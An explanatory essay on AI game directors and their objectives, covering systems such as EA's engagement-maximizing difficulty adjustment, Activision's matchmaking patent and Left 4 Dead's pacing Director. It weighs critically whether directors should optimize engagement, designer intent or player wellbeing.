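# Should AI Game Directors Optimize for Player Wellbeing or Engagement?

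## What an AI game director does and what it can be told to pursue

An AI game director is software that tracks how someone plays a video game and changes the game as they play. It may leave more medicine in a room where a player keeps dying, or bring more strangers into the story for a player who avoids fights and talks to every stranger. Researchers have worked on such systems for decades in shooters, puzzle games, interactive stories and training simulators. With large language models, a director can now also write the characters' dialogue.

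Every director has an objective, the quantity that its makers build or train it to raise. This could be the time people spend playing, the experience the designer had in mind, how well the players' lives go, or whatever the players themselves ask for. The same change to a game often serves all of these objectives. When they conflict, somebody has to decide which comes first, and that decision depends partly on values and partly on facts about what games do to people.

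### The loop

*Experience Management in Multi-player Games* (Zhu and Ontañón, 2019) describes the standard design. The director records the state of the game and what the player does, then uses this to update a player model, which estimates the player's skill, preferences, emotions or likely next move. It scores the changes it could make against its objective and makes the highest-scoring one. It then records the player's response and repeats the process. The objective may consist of goals an author wrote down, such as keeping a story's tension close to an Aristotelian arc. It may also depend on the player, such as reaching the ending this person will enjoy most, or combine the two.

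An early system shows the loop at close range. In 2004 Hunicke and Chapman, in *AI for Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment in Games*, described Hamlet, a set of program libraries inside the engine of the shooter *Half-Life*. Hamlet tracks the damage a player takes at each tick of the game's clock. If damage per tick has mean μ and variance σ², and one hit does not make the next more likely, then total damage after *t* ticks roughly follows a normal distribution with mean μ*t* and variance σ²*t*. A player with health *z* therefore runs out of health with probability

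1 − Φ((*z* − μ*t*) / (σ√*t*)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When Hamlet predicts such a shortfall, and the player keeps dying before the end of the same fight, it can drop a health pack into the scene, strengthen the player's ammunition or make the enemies on screen less accurate. It can also weaken enemies that have yet to appear, which players are less likely to notice but whose effect is harder to predict.

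Hunicke and Chapman sketched two policies for this system. The "comfort zone" policy holds players at about half health. The other policy is for experienced players. It makes supplies scarce and keeps players fighting back from 15 or 20 percent health most of the time. Both policies use the same measurements and adjustments, and differ only in the target a person set.

Hamlet is a case of dynamic difficulty adjustment (DDA), which makes a game easier or harder for a particular player. Other directors work on other parts of a game:

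- A pacing director alternates pressure and rest, as the one in the zombie shooter *Left 4 Dead* does with its waves of enemies.
- A drama manager chooses or reorders story events in response to what the player does.
- An LLM game master is a large language model that narrates a game, plays its characters and rules on the player's actions.

A director can also adjust rewards, prices and opponents. Language models have done the most to widen the range of what it can change. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists dialogue, quests and live content among the things models now produce during play, but finds validated player models and sustained adaptation less well established than AI that plays games. Some designs keep part of the control outside the model. For example, the platform built for *Creating Hybrid Interactive Narrative Systems with LLM* (Clerc,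 Lourdeaux and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to turn the player's typed command into a formal operation on the story world, and applies the operation only if its preconditions hold.

### The loop in symbols

In 2012 Thue and Bulitko, in *Procedural Game Adaptation*, gave the loop a mathematical form that covers most of these systems. They start from a Markov decision process, the usual model of someone who makes one choice after another in a world where the next state depends only on the present state and the present action. For a game it has five parts:

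- *S*, the states that the game and the player can be in.
- *A*, the actions open to the player.
- *P* : *S* × *A* → *S*, the transition function, which gives the state that follows each action. In effect it holds the game's rules and contents.
- *R* : *S* × *A* → ℝ, the reward the player gets from an action in a state.
- π : *S* → *A*, the player's policy, meaning what the player does in each state.

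The rewards of a whole game add up to the player's return, *r* = *r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ. In most uses of this mathematics a program is the agent that collects the reward. Here the player is the agent, and the director (Thue and Bulitko call it a manager) stands outside the process and replaces *P* while the game runs. After each action it computes

*P*ₜ₊₁ = arg max *r*, over all *P* in β(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ).

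The director installs the rule set, among those the designers currently permit, under which the player will collect the most reward. The designers control the system through the function β, which lists the permitted rule sets for every state and action.

The director cannot observe *R*, so it estimates it from the player model, which is a list of numbers. Thue and Bulitko's example is *Annara's Tale*, a game version of Little Red Riding Hood run by a program called PaSSAGE. PaSSAGE rates each player on five styles of play (fighter, method actor, storyteller, tactician, power gamer), all of which start at 1. A player who attacks the wolf gains 40 points as a fighter, so the model becomes (41, 1, 1, 1, 1). Later the player will explore the forest, and the director can choose between a rule set in which a traveller needs help there and one in which giant spiders attack. To estimate an action's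 reward, it multiplies the player's score for each style by the score designers gave the action for that style, then adds the results. Suppose fighting the spiders carries 40 fighter points and helping the traveller carries 40 storyteller points. The estimates are then 41 × 40 = 1,640 and 1 × 40 = 40, so the director chooses the spiders.

Three features of this scheme matter for the choice of objective. First, the director observes only what players do, so, as Thue and Bulitko point out, it can never correct its estimate of *R* by observing the true reward. Second, they assume that players act to maximize their return, so continued play counts as evidence that playing is rewarding. The framework could accommodate players who act differently, because it estimates behaviour separately from reward. Third, the return includes rewards only until the game ends, and *S* does not include lost sleep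 unless someone adds it. The published algorithm looks only one step ahead, because predictions about a player become less accurate the further ahead they go.

Thue and Bulitko describe the return as some aspect of how the player judges the game, such as fun, challenge or a sense of influence, without choosing among them. Their definition ties the return to something the player values, but the algorithm would run just as well on minutes played or money spent. Tripathi and Kapralos (2026), in *AI-Enabled Serious Games*, a history of adaptive training systems, draw the same lesson from fifty years of teaching software: a system that learns by trial and error raises whatever signal its makers supply, whether or not that signal tracks what they care about.

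Players have little chance of seeing what objective someone chose for a director. *Toward a Unified Understanding of Experience Management* (Thue and Bulitko, 2018) treats any game with a manager as simply a game that has the manager embedded in it. Players meet a single set of rules and cannot tell which of them a director has just changed.

### What a studio can put in the blank

Seven quantities come up again and again in arguments about directors.

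| Measure | Meaning | Usual way of measuring it | Usual time span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | How much and how often someone plays | Rounds, sessions, hours or days of play | Minutes to months |
| Retention | The share of players who come back after a given time | Log-ins on a set day after first play, such as day 1, 7 or 30 | Days to weeks |
| Churn | The share of players who stop | No log-in for a period that the operator fixes | Weeks |
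| Monetization | Income from players through purchases or advertising | Payment and advertising records, often as income per player | A day to a player's whole time with the game |
| Enjoyment | How much someone likes playing | A questionnaire straight after play | One session |
| Need satisfaction | The sense of autonomy, competence and connection to others that a game gives | A questionnaire built on a psychological theory of motivation | One session to several weeks |
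| Wellbeing | How well a person's life is going | Reported feelings and life satisfaction | Weeks to years |

Studios can measure engagement, retention, churn and monetization for every player at almost no cost using telemetry, the record of play that a game sends to its operator. Measuring enjoyment, need satisfaction and wellbeing requires asking players, and most won't answer often. This pushes studios towards proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for the ones that matter. In *Difficulty-skill balance does not affect engagement and enjoyment*, Cutting, Deterding and colleagues (2023) note that research prototypes have used questionnaires and emotion sensing, but say they know of no reported commercial dynamic difficulty adjustment system that uses anything except behaviour or game outcomes.

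A proxy does no harm as long as it moves together with the thing it replaces, but an experiment on the phone game *Candy Crush Saga* gives a reason to doubt that it always will. The game grants a fixed number of moves per level, and when a player narrowly fails, it shows how close they came. In *The Candy Crush Sweet Tooth*, Larche, Musielak and Dixon (2016) had about sixty students play up to nine levels each and rate their frustration and their urge to continue after each level. Near-misses, defined as failures by three moves or fewer, frustrated players more than ordinary losses did and far more than wins. They also produced a stronger urge to continue than ordinary losses did (*p* = .05), and about as strong an urge as wins.

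That is a borderline result from one sample of students, who rated their urge on a scale. Nobody measured whether they then played for longer. Still, it illustrates how wanting to play can differ from liking it. If near-misses do lead to more retries, a director that optimizes for retries will come to favour near-misses, while optimizing for enjoyment will lead it to avoid them.

Retention and monetization can also conflict. Larche and colleagues cite figures from 2014 according to which fewer than 3 percent of *Candy Crush* players bought anything, and those who did spent $23.42 a month on average. Every returning player counts equally toward retention, but all revenue apart from advertising comes from that small minority. A change that annoys most players but sells more boosters to a few can therefore lower retention and raise income.

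Even by a single measure, such as hours played, the same choice can help or hurt depending on the time span. Keeping someone up until two in the morning adds to the hours played that night, but it may subtract more from the next month's total if the player wakes up resenting the game and deletes it.

### Flow, the hope that nobody would have to choose

For a long time, the concept of flow seemed to make these distinctions unnecessary in DDA research. The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi used the term for complete absorption in an activity, with clear goals, immediate feedback and a loss of the sense of time. His best-known claim is that flow arises when challenge matches skill. People become anxious or frustrated when a task is too hard and bored when it is too easy. Hunicke and Chapman call the range between these extremes the flow channel, and they designed Hamlet to keep players inside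 it as both difficulty and skill rise.

Flow appealed to engineers because it let them treat a state of mind as a control problem. A program cannot measure absorption, but it can measure a win rate and adjust the opponent until that rate reaches a target. The theory also predicted that enjoyment and engagement would peak at the same point, so a studio that matched challenge to skill would have happier players and longer sessions. *Design Process of a Self Adaptive Smart Serious Games Ecosystem* (Tao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how dynamic difficulty adjustment began as a way to hold players in flow, and how makers of training games now use it to get "better and longer play".

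The evidence that players prefer difficulty matched to their skill is weaker than the claim's popularity suggests. Cutting and colleagues found only five earlier studies that had tested it with an objective measure of difficulty relative to each player's skill, and their results conflicted. In online chess, enjoyment peaked when players were evenly matched, while in a large online mathematics game, people played longer the easier it was. In their own preregistered experiment, 311 people played a small tactical board game against an AI opponent that aimed for a 15-point win for the player, a draw, or a 15-point loss. Every player in the easy group won, and 94 percent in the hard group lost. Yet there was no statistically significant difference between the groups in enjoyment or in the share who chose to play again once they had earned their payment. Average enjoyment on a seven-question scale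 was 39.3, 38.2 and 37.5 in the easy, balanced and hard groups, and 20, 29 and 30 percent chose to play again.

The test lasted about seven minutes, with paid players who were new to the game, so it can't show what happens over months of play. It also had no comparison group with an opponent that didn't adapt. But *Objective difficulty-skill balance impacts perceived balance but not behaviour* (Deterding and Cutting, 2023) similarly found, with 309 players, that the balance of difficulty and skill changed how balanced the game felt but not how players behaved. *Atari Games Challenge* (Jarma Montoya, Manca and colleagues, 2026), a pilot with 19 students on three old console games, found a pattern consistent with flow theory in only one of the games. Players of the boxing game felt less mastery on harder settings and more with practice. In a spelling shooter that most players had not yet understood,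 difficulty made no visible difference to their experience.

Some researchers use DDA more modestly, to hold difficulty to a "design curve", a progression that someone has chosen. *Your Eyes Controlled the Game* (2025) follows this view and describes a virtual-reality training program that sets difficulty from eye movements and other bodily signals. This approach makes the designer's choice explicit again, whereas flow theory had seemed to determine it.

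Even if matching always produced flow, flow would not be the same as wellbeing. In *Flow in Games (and Everything Else)*, an essay in praise of flow, the designer Chen invites readers to recall being so absorbed that they forgot to eat or sleep. That kind of absorption is appealing on a free afternoon, but less so late on a weeknight, when the player needs to sleep.

### A player at midnight

Take one case. It is midnight, and a player with work in the morning is in bed with a puzzle game. The player is tired and has just failed the same level for the twelfth time, two moves short. The game sells a booster, an item that makes the level easier to pass. The director's telemetry contains the hour, the twelve failures, how close each one came and everything this person has bought before. It does not contain the tiredness or the alarm clock, though slower moves might hint at the first. The director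 could:

- leave the level alone and let the player try again;
- make the thirteenth attempt easier without announcing it, or openly offer an easier version;
- keep the level hard, or arrange the pieces so that the next failure is a near one too;
- offer the booster now, at full price or at a discount;
- give the booster away;
- switch to something else, such as another level or a story scene;
- suggest stopping, with a promise that the player's progress will still be there in the morning;
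- ask what the player wants, or follow a setting the player chose earlier, such as no offers after eleven.

Each of these is a candidate *P* in Thue and Bulitko's notation, and the director will rank them by whatever measure stands in for *r*. If the measure is rounds played tonight, the suggestion to stop would rank last. If it is retention over thirty days, that suggestion might rank near the top, or a quiet win followed by sleep might rank higher. If it is tonight's income, the offer would rank high. The designer may also have made the level maddening on purpose, for good reasons. Anyone who would rather forbid a move than give it a low score can use β to remove it from the list, and a law or a player's own setting could also remove it.

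People take four main positions on what the director should pursue. Defenders of engagement want it to increase how much and how often people play, because people who could spend their time on other things show how much they value a game by coming back to it. Defenders of the designer's intention want it to deliver the experience the makers planned, including the frustration, whether or not people play longer as a result. Those who put wellbeing first want it to make the player's life go better, even if that means less play and less income for the studio. Those who put choice first want it to pursue what the player has asked for, within limits the law sets for all studios.

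## The case for optimizing engagement

Defenders of engagement trust what players do more than what they say. Answering a questionnaire takes almost no effort, and people forget, guess or give the answer that sounds respectable. Playing a game takes time, so when someone who could have watched a film or gone to bed opens the same game again, that choice is evidence that the game is worth the time to them. Economists call a preference inferred from choices a revealed preference. Aghdaie, Kolen and colleagues (2018) make this kind of inference in *Realtime Dynamic Modification and Optimization of Gameplay Parameters*, a patent application by the publisher Electronic Arts (EA), where they write that the longer someone plays a game, "the more likely that the user enjoys the game".

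Telemetry also covers players who would ignore a survey. In *EOMM*, an EA paper on choosing opponents in online games, Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues (2017) mention an earlier proposal to train a matchmaking system on players' answers after each match. They object that nobody had used real data to show that enough players would answer.

Studios also have a financial reason to optimize engagement. The games with the highest revenue now earn most of it from small payments spread over a game's lifetime, according to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). Players who leave stop paying, and a free game that loses its players closes, even for the people who still love it. Some games are canceled before a full launch. *Experimentation in Gaming* (Runge, 2025), a guide for studios, describes trial releases in a few test markets as a point at which companies decide whether to launch or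 cancel a game.

When people leave a multiplayer game, they also make it worse for those who stay. Call of Duty's *An Inside Look at Matchmaking* (2024), about Activision's online shooter series, describes a spiral in which weaker players who keep losing quit, the pool shrinks, waits grow longer and connections get worse, until only experts remain. A second post from Call of Duty (2024) reports an experiment in North America that allowed wider skill gaps within a match. Quitting mid-match rose among 80 percent of players, and fewer players returned. When Activision tried narrower gaps, quitting fell for 90 percent of players, but the company did not make the change standard because the most skilled players had a worse time. Activision therefore used quitting and returning to judge its matchmaking, but did not simply maximize overall retention.

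### How Electronic Arts optimized for rounds played

The best-documented director built on this view comes from EA. In *Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment for Maximized Engagement in Digital Games*, Xue, Wu and colleagues (2017) argued that existing difficulty adjustment systems relieved players' frustration moment by moment but could not determine how much help was best in the long run. Their system instead adjusts difficulty across the whole game to maximize the number of rounds a player is expected to play before quitting or finishing.

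Their method applies to games made of levels, where a player must win one level to unlock the next. It describes a player's position by two numbers, the level *k* and the attempt *t*, so someone on their fourth try at level 30 is in state (30, 4). Three things can happen there:

- The player wins and goes on to the first attempt at the next level, state (*k* + 1, 1).
- The player loses and tries again, which leads to state (*k*, *t* + 1).
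- The player quits, after either a win or a loss.

Let *w* be the chance of winning in that state, *c*ᵂ the chance of quitting after a win and *c*ᴸ the chance of quitting after a loss. The expected number of rounds from there on is

*R*(*k*, *t*) = 1 + *w*(1 − *c*ᵂ) *R*(*k* + 1, 1) + (1 − *w*)(1 − *c*ᴸ) *R*(*k*, *t* + 1).

The 1 is the round the player is about to play. The other two terms are the rounds that follow a win and the rounds that follow a loss, each weighted by the probability of that outcome. EA estimated the two quitting rates from past players, counting anyone who did not play for seven days as having quit. The director controls only *w*, within the range the game's content allows.

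Finishing the last level is worth zero further rounds, and Xue and colleagues cut off retries at the thirtieth attempt, which they set to be worth one round. A computer can work backwards from those fixed values, finding the best *w* for the states just before them, then for the states before those, and so on to the start of the game. The formula is linear in *w*, so the best value always lies at one end of the permitted range, and the rule does not target the even match that flow theory recommends. The director should make the round as easy as it can if (1 − *c*ᵂ) *R*(*k* + 1, 1) is larger than (1 − *c*ᴸ) *R*(*k*, *t* + 1), and as hard as it can if it is smaller.

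A two-level game with invented numbers illustrates the consequences. The director can set the chance of winning anywhere from 25 to 75 percent. Nobody quits after a win, but 20 percent of players quit after their first loss on a level, and 60 percent quit after their second. A third attempt counts as one final round.

| State | Rounds to come after a win | Rounds to come after a loss | Best chance of winning | Expected rounds |
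|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2, attempt 2 | 0 | 0.4 × 1 = 0.40 | 25% | 1 + 0.75 × 0.40 = 1.30 |
| Level 2, attempt 1 | 0 | 0.8 × 1.30 = 1.04 | 25% | 1 + 0.75 × 1.04 = 1.78 |
| Level 1, attempt 2 | 1.78 | 0.4 × 1 = 0.40 | 75% | 1 + 0.75 × 1.78 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 2.435 |
| Level 1, attempt 1 | 1.78 | 0.8 × 2.435 = 1.948 | 25% | 1 + 0.25 × 1.78 + 0.75 × 1.948 = 2.906 |

The best policy makes the first attempt at level 1 hard and the second easy. Most players lose the first attempt, but few quit after one loss, and those who stay usually win before a second loss drives them away. This policy yields 2.91 rounds per player, compared with 2.32 if every round is as easy as possible and 2.49 if every round is as hard as possible. But if more than about 27 percent of players quit after losing once on level 1, the director should make the first attempt easy too.

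Level 2 is hard throughout because it is the last level, and a player who wins it has no more rounds to play. That reason would not apply if the studio kept adding levels, but maximizing rounds would still favor delaying a win wherever a retry would lead to more rounds than progress would. Xue and colleagues wanted a similar effect. They chose to count rounds partly because this stops the program from making the game too easy and rushing players to the end.

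### What the experiment found

EA tried the method in a mobile puzzle game of the same type as *Candy Crush Saga*, with more than two hundred levels. Each round starts from one of a hundred arrangements of the board. On one level, players won 75 percent of rounds on the easiest arrangement and 15 percent on the hardest. At the start of a round, EA's server looked up the optimal chance of winning for that level and attempt, then picked at random among the five most suitable boards. Xue and colleagues required that players not notice the adjustment, since visible help would spoil their sense of accomplishment, but this also means players cannot consent to the help.

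The experiment began two weeks after the game's worldwide release. A control group got boards at random, as the game normally did. The share of players under the director rose from 10 to 40 to 70 percent over three phases, the last of which had run for about four months when the paper appeared. Adjusted for group size, players under the director played 4.4 to 7.9 percent more rounds a day than the control group, and their total playing time was 4.4 to 9.0 percent higher. The paper's headline figure of "up to 9%" comes from Android phones in the second phase. Revenue from in-game purchases did not differ significantly. Xue and colleagues suggest this was because the director mostly retained players who were about to leave, and such players are less likely to spend.

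The experiment was randomized, ran for months in a commercial game and raised engagement, as intended. But it is nearly a decade old, and EA did not ask the players whether they enjoyed the game more or were glad of the extra time. The published totals do not distinguish between more people staying and the same people playing longer each day. The paper also does not report whether the director made the game easier or harder on average. The control group got random boards, so a simple rule such as "give an easy board after five losses" might have worked just as well. Without revenue figures, readers cannot tell how large a change in income the test could have missed.

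### Predicting who is about to leave

The 2017 system treated all players on the same level and attempt alike. EA's patent application uses the same recursion but tailors the prediction to each player. In it, Aghdaie and colleagues describe a program that learns from past players which facts are associated with quitting. These may include how often someone plays, how many attempts each level takes them, what they have spent, and their age, gender, location and social class. The program then compares a new player with similar people to estimate how likely that player is to quit and what level of challenge will keep them playing.

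The two estimates lead to different adjustments. If a player's estimated risk of leaving passes a threshold, the director immediately makes the game easier to get them through the current level. It uses the estimate of challenge for longer-term adjustments. Someone who clears levels quickly while their sessions grow shorter is probably bored, so the director raises the whole difficulty curve ahead of them. To measure how hard a setting is, EA could track how often people fail with it or test it with automated players of different skill. The director might change things such as the board, the character's speed and accuracy, the supply of lives, and even how responsive the controls are. Adjusting an enemy's health is suitable only in games that do not display it. The granted version of the patent (Aghdaie, Kolen and colleagues, 2022) claims a separate difficulty curve for each player and, in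 one variant, a win rate calculated to reach a set threshold of engagement. A patent covers what a company wants to keep others from copying, so none of this proves that a particular EA game works this way.

A game director can also keep people playing by choosing their opponents. In one popular EA game, Chen and colleagues found that about 2.7 percent of players stopped for a week after two losses followed by a win, compared with 5.1 percent after three losses. The figure was 3.7 percent after three wins and 4.9 percent after two wins followed by a loss. When a player who has just lost twice meets one who has just won twice, the two players' risks of stopping therefore add up to about 7.6 percent if the player on the losing streak wins, and 8.8 percent if the other player does. A system built to keep people playing should therefore match players on a losing streak with opponents they can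 beat. Chen and colleagues' method pairs everyone in the queue at once to minimize the total risk. They tested it only in simulation, and the percentages may partly reflect what kind of people lose three times in a row.

A more recent design, described by Mi and Gao (2025) in *Engagement-Oriented Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment*, needs no history of other players and adjusts difficulty when a player's playing time falls. If a player spends less and less time on one challenge, the program treats it as too hard and weakens the opponents or strengthens the player's allies. If time falls from one challenge to the next, it treats the game as too easy and does the reverse. It leaves the player's own visible attributes alone because changing them would reveal the adjustment.

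Mi and Gao had 100 people aged 19 to 29 play seven small games of different genres in three versions: one without adjustment, one that monitored playing time but only changed the overall skill of the computer's characters, and the full system. Each version took two weeks, and the order varied between players. Average playing time was 181 minutes without adjustment, 215 with the skill-only version and 237 with the full system. Scores on an engagement questionnaire covering immersion, presence, flow and absorption rose in the same order, from 16.4 to 18.8 to 21.2.

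Here playing time and questionnaire scores rose together, as defenders of engagement would predict. But the evidence is weaker than a sample of 100 players suggests. Mi and Gao report a test statistic of 14 for both measures, the highest value possible when seven items are ranked under three conditions, so they evidently compared seven genre averages rather than 100 individuals. The full system came out ahead in every genre, but these averages reveal little about how much individual players differed, or whether some were worse off. The questionnaire measures how absorbed players were, which is close to what playing time already captures, and not whether they thought the time was well spent.

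### When the objective is spending

The same methods can be used to increase revenue. Chen and colleagues note that their objective could be playing time "or even spending", and Xue and colleagues checked revenue because they thought it might conflict with engagement. Many defenders of engagement want to keep the two aims separate. Columbia Business School, drawing on a later experiment with 330,000 players, advises companies to make games easier for people at risk of leaving and to put engagement ahead of immediate revenue.

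A patent that Activision filed for in 2015 and received in 2017 shows what a director with the other priority might do. *System and method for driving microtransactions in multiplayer video games* describes a program that identifies an item a player might want but doesn't own, puts the player in a match with someone who owns it, and records whether the player then buys it. For example, it can match a beginner with an expert whose weapons the beginner may want to copy. As GamesRadar+ pointed out, the program can then place the buyer in matches where the new weapon works especially well, so that the purchase seems worthwhile.

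Activision said that a research team separate from its game studios had filed the patent, and that the patent "has not been implemented in-game" (Gwaltney, 2017, *Activision Patent Encourages Microtransaction Spending Through Matchmaking*). In 2024 the company said that the money players spend plays no part in Call of Duty's matchmaking. Both statements are the company's own, and the patent itself doesn't show that Activision ever used the idea.

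The Activision design shows how a purchase can be poor evidence of what a player values. The program chooses matches in which the purchased weapon performs well, and the buyer judges the weapon by that performance. A second purchase then reflects a belief about weapons that the seller has arranged to be too favourable. This weakens the strict revealed-preference argument that a purchase should be better evidence of value than an hour of play because people part with money less readily than with a spare evening.

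### What a return visit reveals

The same objection applies to playing time, in milder forms. Someone who opens a puzzle game every time they sit down on a train may be acting from habit, without comparing it with anything else. A player on level 180 of 200 may carry on to avoid wasting the effort already spent, even though they would not start the game today. A daily bonus that expires at midnight can bring people back at 11:50 p.m. Their return shows that they would rather play for ten minutes than lose the bonus, but the operator chose to make it expire.

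*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) presents a mathematical model of a platform that wants to make users better off but can observe only their engagement. The users make choices in the moment that conflict with what they want on reflection, so they can have long sessions and get very little out of them. The platform can also make a series of changes that each raise engagement, until users suddenly quit altogether. In the model, some kinds of change that raise engagement make users better off, and others make them worse off. The paper proves that engagement can rise without benefiting users, but it concerns media consumption in general and does not show how often this happens in games.

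Defenders have good replies to much of this. Habits are often worth having, such as playing chess every evening. Progress built up over months is part of what people enjoy in a long game, so staying to see the end is not necessarily a mistake. Players also leave in large numbers, which suggests that games don't have much of a hold over them. A studio worried about expiring bonuses can forbid its director to use them, or remove the deadline for a random group of players and see how many still play. Above all, defenders recommend measuring engagement over a long period, so that extra play tonight counts as a loss if it reduces later play by more.

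This last reply is the most important, and it works only if studios wait. Runge reports that teams running weekly events have at most a week to measure each one, and that pressure to act makes careful experiments difficult. If players quit as abruptly as in the 2022 model, a studio could see months of encouraging figures before a bad one. Waiting longer also doesn't solve a second problem. Playing time is the strongest evidence that people value a game when nobody has tuned the game to increase it. A director that searches for whatever brings people back will use pressure as readily as quality if both work, and telemetry records the same log-in for each. Forbidding particular tricks helps, but a defender of optimizing engagement who does so has accepted that some play shouldn't count, and needs something other than playing time to identify it.

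### What this view recommends at midnight

A director built on EA's method would probably make the thirteenth board easy for the tired player who has failed a level twelve times, without telling the player. Many players are close to quitting for good by the twelfth loss, so a win now leads to more future rounds than another retry. The method gives the director no reason to sell the booster unless the purchase would keep the player in the game, because the director is optimizing for rounds played.

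A director that optimizes engagement also doesn't need to keep this person awake. EA's measure counts rounds over the whole game, and someone who stops at midnight and returns the next evening has not quit. But EA's states contain only a level and an attempt, so the director could not account for the time of day. A defender of engagement would add the hour to the player model, test a suggestion to stop, and keep it if the people who saw it played more over the following months.

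## The case for serving the designer's intended experience

Good games often make people feel bad for a while. A horror game frightens them, and a tragedy takes away a character they have spent hours protecting. Maximizing playing time would drag out a story that ought to end, and maximizing the player's mood from minute to minute would take the fear out of horror. Defenders of the designer's intention therefore want a director to follow the designer's plan instead of optimizing for playing time or wellbeing, and to let players decide whether they want the experience.

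Roberts, Riedl and Isbell (2009), in *Beyond Adversarial*, describe a director of this kind as a surrogate for the designer. They object to game AI that only tries to win, because players can enjoy a hard-fought loss more than an easy victory. A program should therefore judge the whole sequence of events, not just the result. In chess, it might move its knight to a square that looks strong but lets the player win the knight with the right pawn move. If it could either guarantee its own victory or leave the player one way to win, it should leave the player that chance, preferably where the player can see it, because that creates suspense.

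Players can't plan such moments for themselves, since a surprise they had asked for would not surprise them, and this is a good reason to leave the planning to an author. *We are in control*, a designer's essay in Game Developer, argues more bluntly that players come to designers for an experience and that "we're not serving them". Roberts and colleagues justify the author's control by the enjoyment it produces, whereas the essay relies on the player's decision to come. That decision could also justify a game that leaves people miserable, provided they knew what they were choosing.

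### How Left 4 Dead paces fear

The best-known director of this type runs *Left 4 Dead* (2008), a shooter in which four players escape through crowds of zombies. According to GamesRadar's *The Making Of... Left 4 Dead*, the developers wanted tension to rise and fall as it does in a horror film. They first tried scripting events at fixed places, but players memorized them. Michael Booth, who led the studio where the game began, had also noticed that constant combat tires people and long quiet stretches bore them. Their system, the Director, therefore alternates combat and quiet at times players can't memorize.

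Booth, in *The AI Systems of Left 4 Dead*, explains how it estimates each Survivor's "emotional intensity", a single number. The number rises when:

- the Infected injure the player, in proportion to the damage;
- the player becomes incapacitated, and can't get up without a teammate's help;
- the Infected pull or push the player off a ledge;
- an Infected dies nearby, with closer deaths counting for more.

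Intensity decays towards zero over time, except while Infected are fighting the player. The Director uses the highest of the four players' values to move through four phases.

| Phase | What the Director does | When the phase ends |
|---|---|---|
| Build-up | Adds threats at the full rate | The highest intensity crosses a peak threshold |
| Sustained peak | Continues at the full rate | After 3 to 5 seconds |
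| Fade | Cuts new threats to a minimum while the current fight plays out | The highest intensity has dropped out of the peak range |
| Rest | Keeps new threats to a minimum | After 30 to 45 seconds, or once the team has gone far enough towards the next safe room |

At the full rate, the Director can add wanderers, which drift about until they notice someone, and special Infected, which have abilities such as dragging a player away from the group. It can also send mobs of 20 to 30 zombies at random intervals, which range from 90 to 180 seconds on normal difficulty. During rest periods, it sends no mobs or new special Infected, and it adds no wanderers until the team is calm.

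Suppose intensity runs from 0 to 100 and the threshold is 80 (both invented for this example). The team leaves a safe room with all four players near zero, and the Director begins the build-up. After two minutes, 25 zombies attack from behind. Three players shoot them from a distance, which adds little intensity, so they settle around 40. A Smoker, a special Infected with a very long tongue, drags the fourth player away, and the damage raises that player's intensity to 85. The Director now treats the whole team as at its peak. It keeps adding threats for a few seconds, then stops.

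The fourth player's intensity can't fall until teammates have killed the attackers. The rest period begins only after that intensity drops out of the peak range. Without the fade phase, the end of the fight would use up much of the rest period, leaving players little time to heal and reload before the next build-up.

Even then, players may meet a boss. The Director places bosses at roughly regular distances along the route when the map starts, and the pacing rules don't affect them. Booth exempted them because leaving bosses out would change the overall pacing too much, and because the designers wanted bosses to disrupt the rhythm.

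Unlike EA's director, which also has a different target, this system doesn't estimate how long anyone will keep playing, and it doesn't learn. It follows a rhythm its designers wrote, so it can't develop a profitable trick they never considered.

But the intensity number only approximates fear. A veteran who kills zombies at close range for fun raises it just as a terrified beginner does, and a player who hears the Witch, a boss, sobbing in the dark may be very frightened while the number falls to zero. In *Replayable Cooperative Game Design*, Booth calls the estimate crude but says the resulting pacing works, citing sales of more than 2.5 million retail copies in six months and over 40 industry awards. Those figures reflect the whole game, including the art, the teamwork and the zombies. Booth compares the number of enemies before and after the Director's adjustments, but not how players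 felt with and without the Director.

### Scoring whole stories

Pacing a game requires only a rough idea of the last few minutes of play. Drama management is harder because the program must judge whether events form a good story. In search-based drama management, which Bates proposed in 1992 and Weyhrauch developed in 1997, an author breaks the story into plot points and writes a function that scores complete sequences of them. The program searches possible continuations, using a model of the player's likely behavior, and takes the action with the highest expected score.

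*Search-Based Drama Management in the Interactive Fiction Anchorhead* (Nelson and Mateas, 2005) applies this method to one day of a text-based horror story. The drama manager can make a plot point happen, hint at it, block it temporarily or permanently, or end the game. For example, after a shopkeeper opens a puzzle box for the player, the manager can temporarily stop the player from getting an amulet that belongs to another subplot, which makes the player more likely to follow up on what was in the box.

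The score of a story is a weighted sum,

score = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*₇*f*₇,

where each feature *f* runs from 0 to 1 and the author sets the weights *w*. Three features reward stories that stay in one place, follow one train of thought, and give the player a reason to expect what happens next. Two more reward a beginning that mixes the subplots and an ending that sticks to one. The sixth feature, "choices", measures how much freedom the player has over what comes next. Without it, a manager with enough power to block events would force everyone through the single best story and defeat the purpose of an interactive one.

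The seventh feature, "manipulativity", lowers the appeal of actions that seem manipulative. The author rates each action's manipulativity by how likely the player is to notice something suspicious, so a subtle hint may get a better rating than an event that happens out of nowhere, even if both lead the player to the same place.

The method assumes that a function can capture an author's taste and that search can then steer the story. Nelson and Mateas tested only the second assumption, using simulated players. In Weyhrauch's smaller story, the average managed story had scored at the 97th percentile of unmanaged ones. In *Anchorhead*, when the simulated player ignored hints, the average was at the 64th percentile and the median at the 59th. The program had two seconds for each decision, and a larger story has far more possible continuations. Neither result shows whether human readers would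 prefer the higher-scoring stories.

Later optimization-based managers keep the idea of an author's goals but find other ways to reach them. One method that Roberts and colleagues describe has the author specify how often each complete story should occur. (Its name is a targeted trajectory distribution Markov decision process.) Suppose the author wants half of all playthroughs to include a betrayal. With a hint, 80 percent of players will take the path that leads to it, and without one, 30 percent will. If the manager gives the hint with probability *p*, it needs

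0.8*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*) = 0.5,

so *p* = 0.4. It hints in 40 percent of playthroughs, and people who replay the game don't keep getting the same story.

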